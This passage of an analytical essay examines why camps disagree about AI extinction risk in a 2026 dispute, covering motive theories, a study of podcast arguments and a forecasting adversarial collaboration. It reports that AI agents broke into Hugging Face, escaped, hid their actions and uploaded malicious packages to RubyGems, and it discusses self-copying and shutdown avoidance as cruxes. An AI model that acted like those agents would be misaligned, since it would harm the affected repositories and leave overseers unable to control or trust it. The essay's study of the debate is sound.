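Some of the attacks did spread quickly. Within a day of Coxon's announcement, Parker Thayer, an investigator at the conservative Capital Research Center, called it the start of a sophisticated publicity operation. Townhall and PJ Media repeated his work over the next two days. Anyone who thinks three quick reposts prove coordination among effective altruists should suspect coordination here too. But in both cases, people who agree with one another may have read the same posts.

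The obvious explanation for Zuckerberg's position, profit, does not distinguish him from Altman and Musk, who also run companies that hope to make money from AI but agreed with Amodei. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November Meta's own chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that humanity could lose control of AI systems that improve themselves. Wang and Zuckerberg both depend on Meta's success, so it cannot explain why they said different things.

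If rivalry explains these positions, a company that is behind should oppose a slowdown and a leader should welcome it. Zuckerberg, Amodei and Altman fit this pattern, but Musk, whose company was also trying to catch up, does not. Rivalry may explain more about governments. Many American politicians fear losing to China, and China had little reason to welcome an essay that also supported chip controls.

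Party loyalty, or loyalty to himself, could plausibly explain Trump's remarks, since he compared the warnings to accusations against him. But other Republicans reacted differently. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a version of the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, the same day that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The Stanford Review notes that both men had taken donations from Anthropic. By the end of September, AI companies were promising at the White House to police themselves.

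Sankar suggested that Silicon Valley was suffering from "collective psychosis". Știrile ProTV's *CTO-ul Palantir susține că cercetătorii IA s-au apucat de fumat* reports his claim that many researchers had taken up smoking to show how strongly they believe in AI, which they expect to cure cancer. He gave no evidence. Even if he is right, these researchers are hopeful about AI, so his claim doesn't explain why anyone fears extinction.

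| Explanation | Is the cause present? | Does it predict this view? | Is it commoner here than among comparable people who disagree? | Does it work regardless of the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm because of effective altruist ties | Yes, among organisers and investigators | Yes | Unknown: nobody compared signatories with colleagues who did not sign | Partly: many members were alarmed before July |
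| Alarm as company marketing | Yes, for executives | No: promises also sell AI | No: Meta and Nvidia want sales too | Unknown |
| Refusal because of profit | Yes, for executives | Partly: a slowdown could cost them money | No: Altman and Musk supported a slower pace | Unknown |
| Refusal because of rivalry | Yes | Yes, for those who are behind | Partly: Musk is an exception | Unknown |
| Refusal because of party | Yes, for Trump | Yes, in his case | Partly: Obernolte is an exception | Unclear: Trump later welcomed safety pledges |

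### What Coxon believed before

*Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) disputes the popular account of Coxon as a programmer who looked at his work one day and was horrified. Goertzel thinks Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" who went to work for big technology companies and then chose his moment to speak, with help from a network that knows how to manipulate the media. Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear seems sincere.

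The 2022 scholarship supports Goertzel's chronology. The order matters because outsiders learn much more about a company from someone who joins unworried and leaves frightened than from someone who was already frightened on arrival.

But Coxon's belief could be true even if it is old, and Townhall itself says that its findings do not necessarily disprove his claims. The belief also can't fully explain why he left in September, because he had apparently held it while working for two AI companies. He wrote that the Hugging Face attack had made an agreement to slow down more achievable. So he probably chose his moment, as Goertzel says, but his choice depended partly on what the agents had done.

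Outsiders can independently check some of what he said, including his claim that people who build AI really believe it could kill everyone. According to the Free Press Journal, an employee at a leading laboratory, possibly his own, publicly backed him and put the odds of catastrophic harm above 10%. Bilal Chughtai, who worked on safety at Google DeepMind, resigned with a similar warning. Safety researchers were probably worried before they were hired, so a survey of all employees would be better evidence.

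Goertzel's own view is also old. The notes to his debate with Shapira link to his 2010 essay "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", about the organisation now called MIRI. He leads SingularityNET, an AI project with a cryptocurrency token, and wants AGI to arrive sooner. He rejected the argument for doom long before the token existed, so it did not cause his original opinion. But if Coxon's history makes his resignation less informative about AI, then Goertzel's history makes his dismissal of it less informative too. The arguments in his 2010 essay may still be good.

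### Evidence as a cause

The campaign theory and the profit theory both leave out the possibility that people reacted to what the agents did. Effective altruists had been organising and AI companies had been chasing profit for years, but the run of break-ins was new. Fortune (2026) reported that anxiety about AI had reached a record high after the revelations about Hugging Face. The Nation reported that OpenAI's agents also hit RubyGems, a repository of code used across the software industry. Researchers said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages, though OpenAI called their actions "benign".

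Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the Hugging Face incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. The Stanford Review points out that she used to work at Coefficient Giving. Her background may have influenced that judgement, but anyone can check it against the report. OpenAI itself disclosed the original attack, even though it had reason to play the incident down.

The same evidence supports a calmer interpretation. The Nation acknowledges that the agents did not display superhuman intelligence, and yomoyomo says that OpenAI's executives had ignored employees' repeated warnings about poor security. One person might reasonably conclude that better security would have prevented the attack, while another might conclude that more capable agents would get past it. Both are responding to the evidence, but they disagree about how AI systems will behave as they improve.

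Alexander and Pinker disagree in a similar way. Pinker argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit, because any intelligent system solves some problems better than others and has to learn about the world by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, and he expects AI to keep improving until it is more intelligent than humans. Neither argument depends on what its author thinks of effective altruism.

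### Causal premises and values

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) analysed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running science and technology programme, to find out where such arguments diverge. The version revised in September 2026 covers interviews from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models broke each guest's argument into premises, including unstated ones, and sorted them into types. They then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and classified 82% of the pairs as reaching incompatible conclusions.

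The researchers looked especially for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two people settled their other differences. For example, LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks helpful AI systems will protect people from harmful ones, as spam filters do. Yampolskiy compares keeping a superintelligence under control forever to building a perpetual motion machine, because the AI's makers would need bug-free software for a century or more. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether people could recover from a failure.

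| Type of premise | Share of premises in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The rest were about definitions, so two-thirds of the root disagreements were about causes or forecasts. The abstract of an earlier version of *Why They Disagree* reported no significant disagreement on moral values about extinction or jobs. The newer figures suggest that values matter a little. They matter more in the debate about AI companions, where people disagree about whether a relationship with a machine can be good.

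Pessimists also used slightly longer arguments, averaging 5.85 premises against 5.47 for optimists. This gives some support to Pinker's complaint that people concerned about AI risk pile one assumption on another, but the difference is less than half a premise.

Koçak and her colleagues say they make no claims about why the speakers argue as they do. A guest who dislikes regulation might express that dislike as a forecast that AI will improve slowly, and the method would classify it as a forecast. The guests are also unlikely to be typical of either camp. Two of the three language models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, both parties to the 2026 dispute. Human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 arguments that the models extracted, but this check did not cover how the arguments were compared.

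### Eight weeks of disagreement

An adversarial collaboration brings together people who disagree, so that they can work out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024. It recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI risk. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were also experts in relevant fields, all recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and by other effective altruists.

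Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and in video calls, and made forecasts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well. They also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about the risk by 2100.

| Median estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
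|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's median estimate started at 250 times the skeptics' and ended at about 167 times. Many participants said the project's arguments were not why they changed their estimates. Both groups gave about a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100, a question on which people often disagree. But the median skeptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

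One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Skeptics generally distrusted long theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations would influence them. The concerned group said they would worry less if no such capabilities appeared by 2030. Even so, the researchers calculated that resolving a top crux would close, on average, only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

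Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, so community influence may be a cause in both camps, although a peer's change of mind can also be evidence. The researchers suggested that motives unrelated to the evidence may have kept the groups apart. A commenter on their summary thought such motives would affect the concerned more, because they would be among the most important people in history if they were right, while a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. But superforecasters also have reputations to protect, which depend on not being taken in by dramatic predictions.

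Open Philanthropy funded the project and helped choose the participants on one side, which is a reason for caution. But the result did not favour its views, since weeks of discussion with people it had recommended barely changed the skeptics' minds. A peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*.

More recent evidence counts against the skeptics' caution about AI progress. A September 2025 follow-up to an earlier tournament run by the same institute found that experts and superforecasters had both badly underestimated AI progress. According to You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that later occurred. But the skeptics in the 2023 project already expected powerful AI this century, so faster progress does not settle their disagreement about extinction.

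METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is closer to the crux. The agents escaped and tried to hide what they had done, though this is not the same as copying themselves or resisting shutdown. The institute could ask the 22 participants for new estimates. Skeptics who had said that demonstrations would influence them should either raise their estimates or be able to explain why this one doesn't count.

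### Rules for an even-handed account

The case suggests five rules:

1. Look for the same kinds of causes in both camps. A reporter who traces Encode AI's funders should also trace the funders of the organisations attacking it.
2. Require the same standard of proof. If Coxon's $20,000 scholarship is enough to discount his warning, then Goertzel's token is enough to discount his reply.
3. Compare people who are alike in most respects but disagree. Wang and Zuckerberg are a better comparison than Coxon and Trump, and two pretraining researchers at the same company, only one of whom signed the letter, would be better still.
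4. Include evidence and arguments among the causes, and ask whether the person would have held the same view without them.
5. Declare any stake in the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute named its funder in its summary, so readers could take that into account.

Following these rules takes time. Thayer published his theory within a day, but comparing the people who signed the letter with those who didn't would take months and require the companies' cooperation.

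### Equal method and unequal findings

Applying the same rules to both camps doesn't require reaching the same verdict on each, though a critic might object that it creates a false balance by putting a president who calls a danger a hoax on the same level as researchers who spent weeks investigating it. A tax inspector who audits two shops in the same way may find that only one has been cheating, and would be wrong to report that both had cheated a little.

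In the 2026 dispute, the evidence is stronger for some people and claims than for others. There is better evidence that political or personal loyalty affected Trump's response than that marketing affected Coxon's. There is also firm evidence that Coxon planned his announcement with some help, since the interview appeared 18 minutes before it and Kokotajlo had counselled him. Johnston argues that industry insiders and political groups did much to promote the attacks on people like Coxon, but says only that the hostile tabloid articles look as if they may have been planted. Softening any of these findings to make the camps look equal would make the account less accurate.

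The findings about the two camps could also become more unequal. If the institute questioned its participants again and found that only one camp had responded to new evidence as it had said it would, an even-handed account would have to include that result, whichever camp it was.
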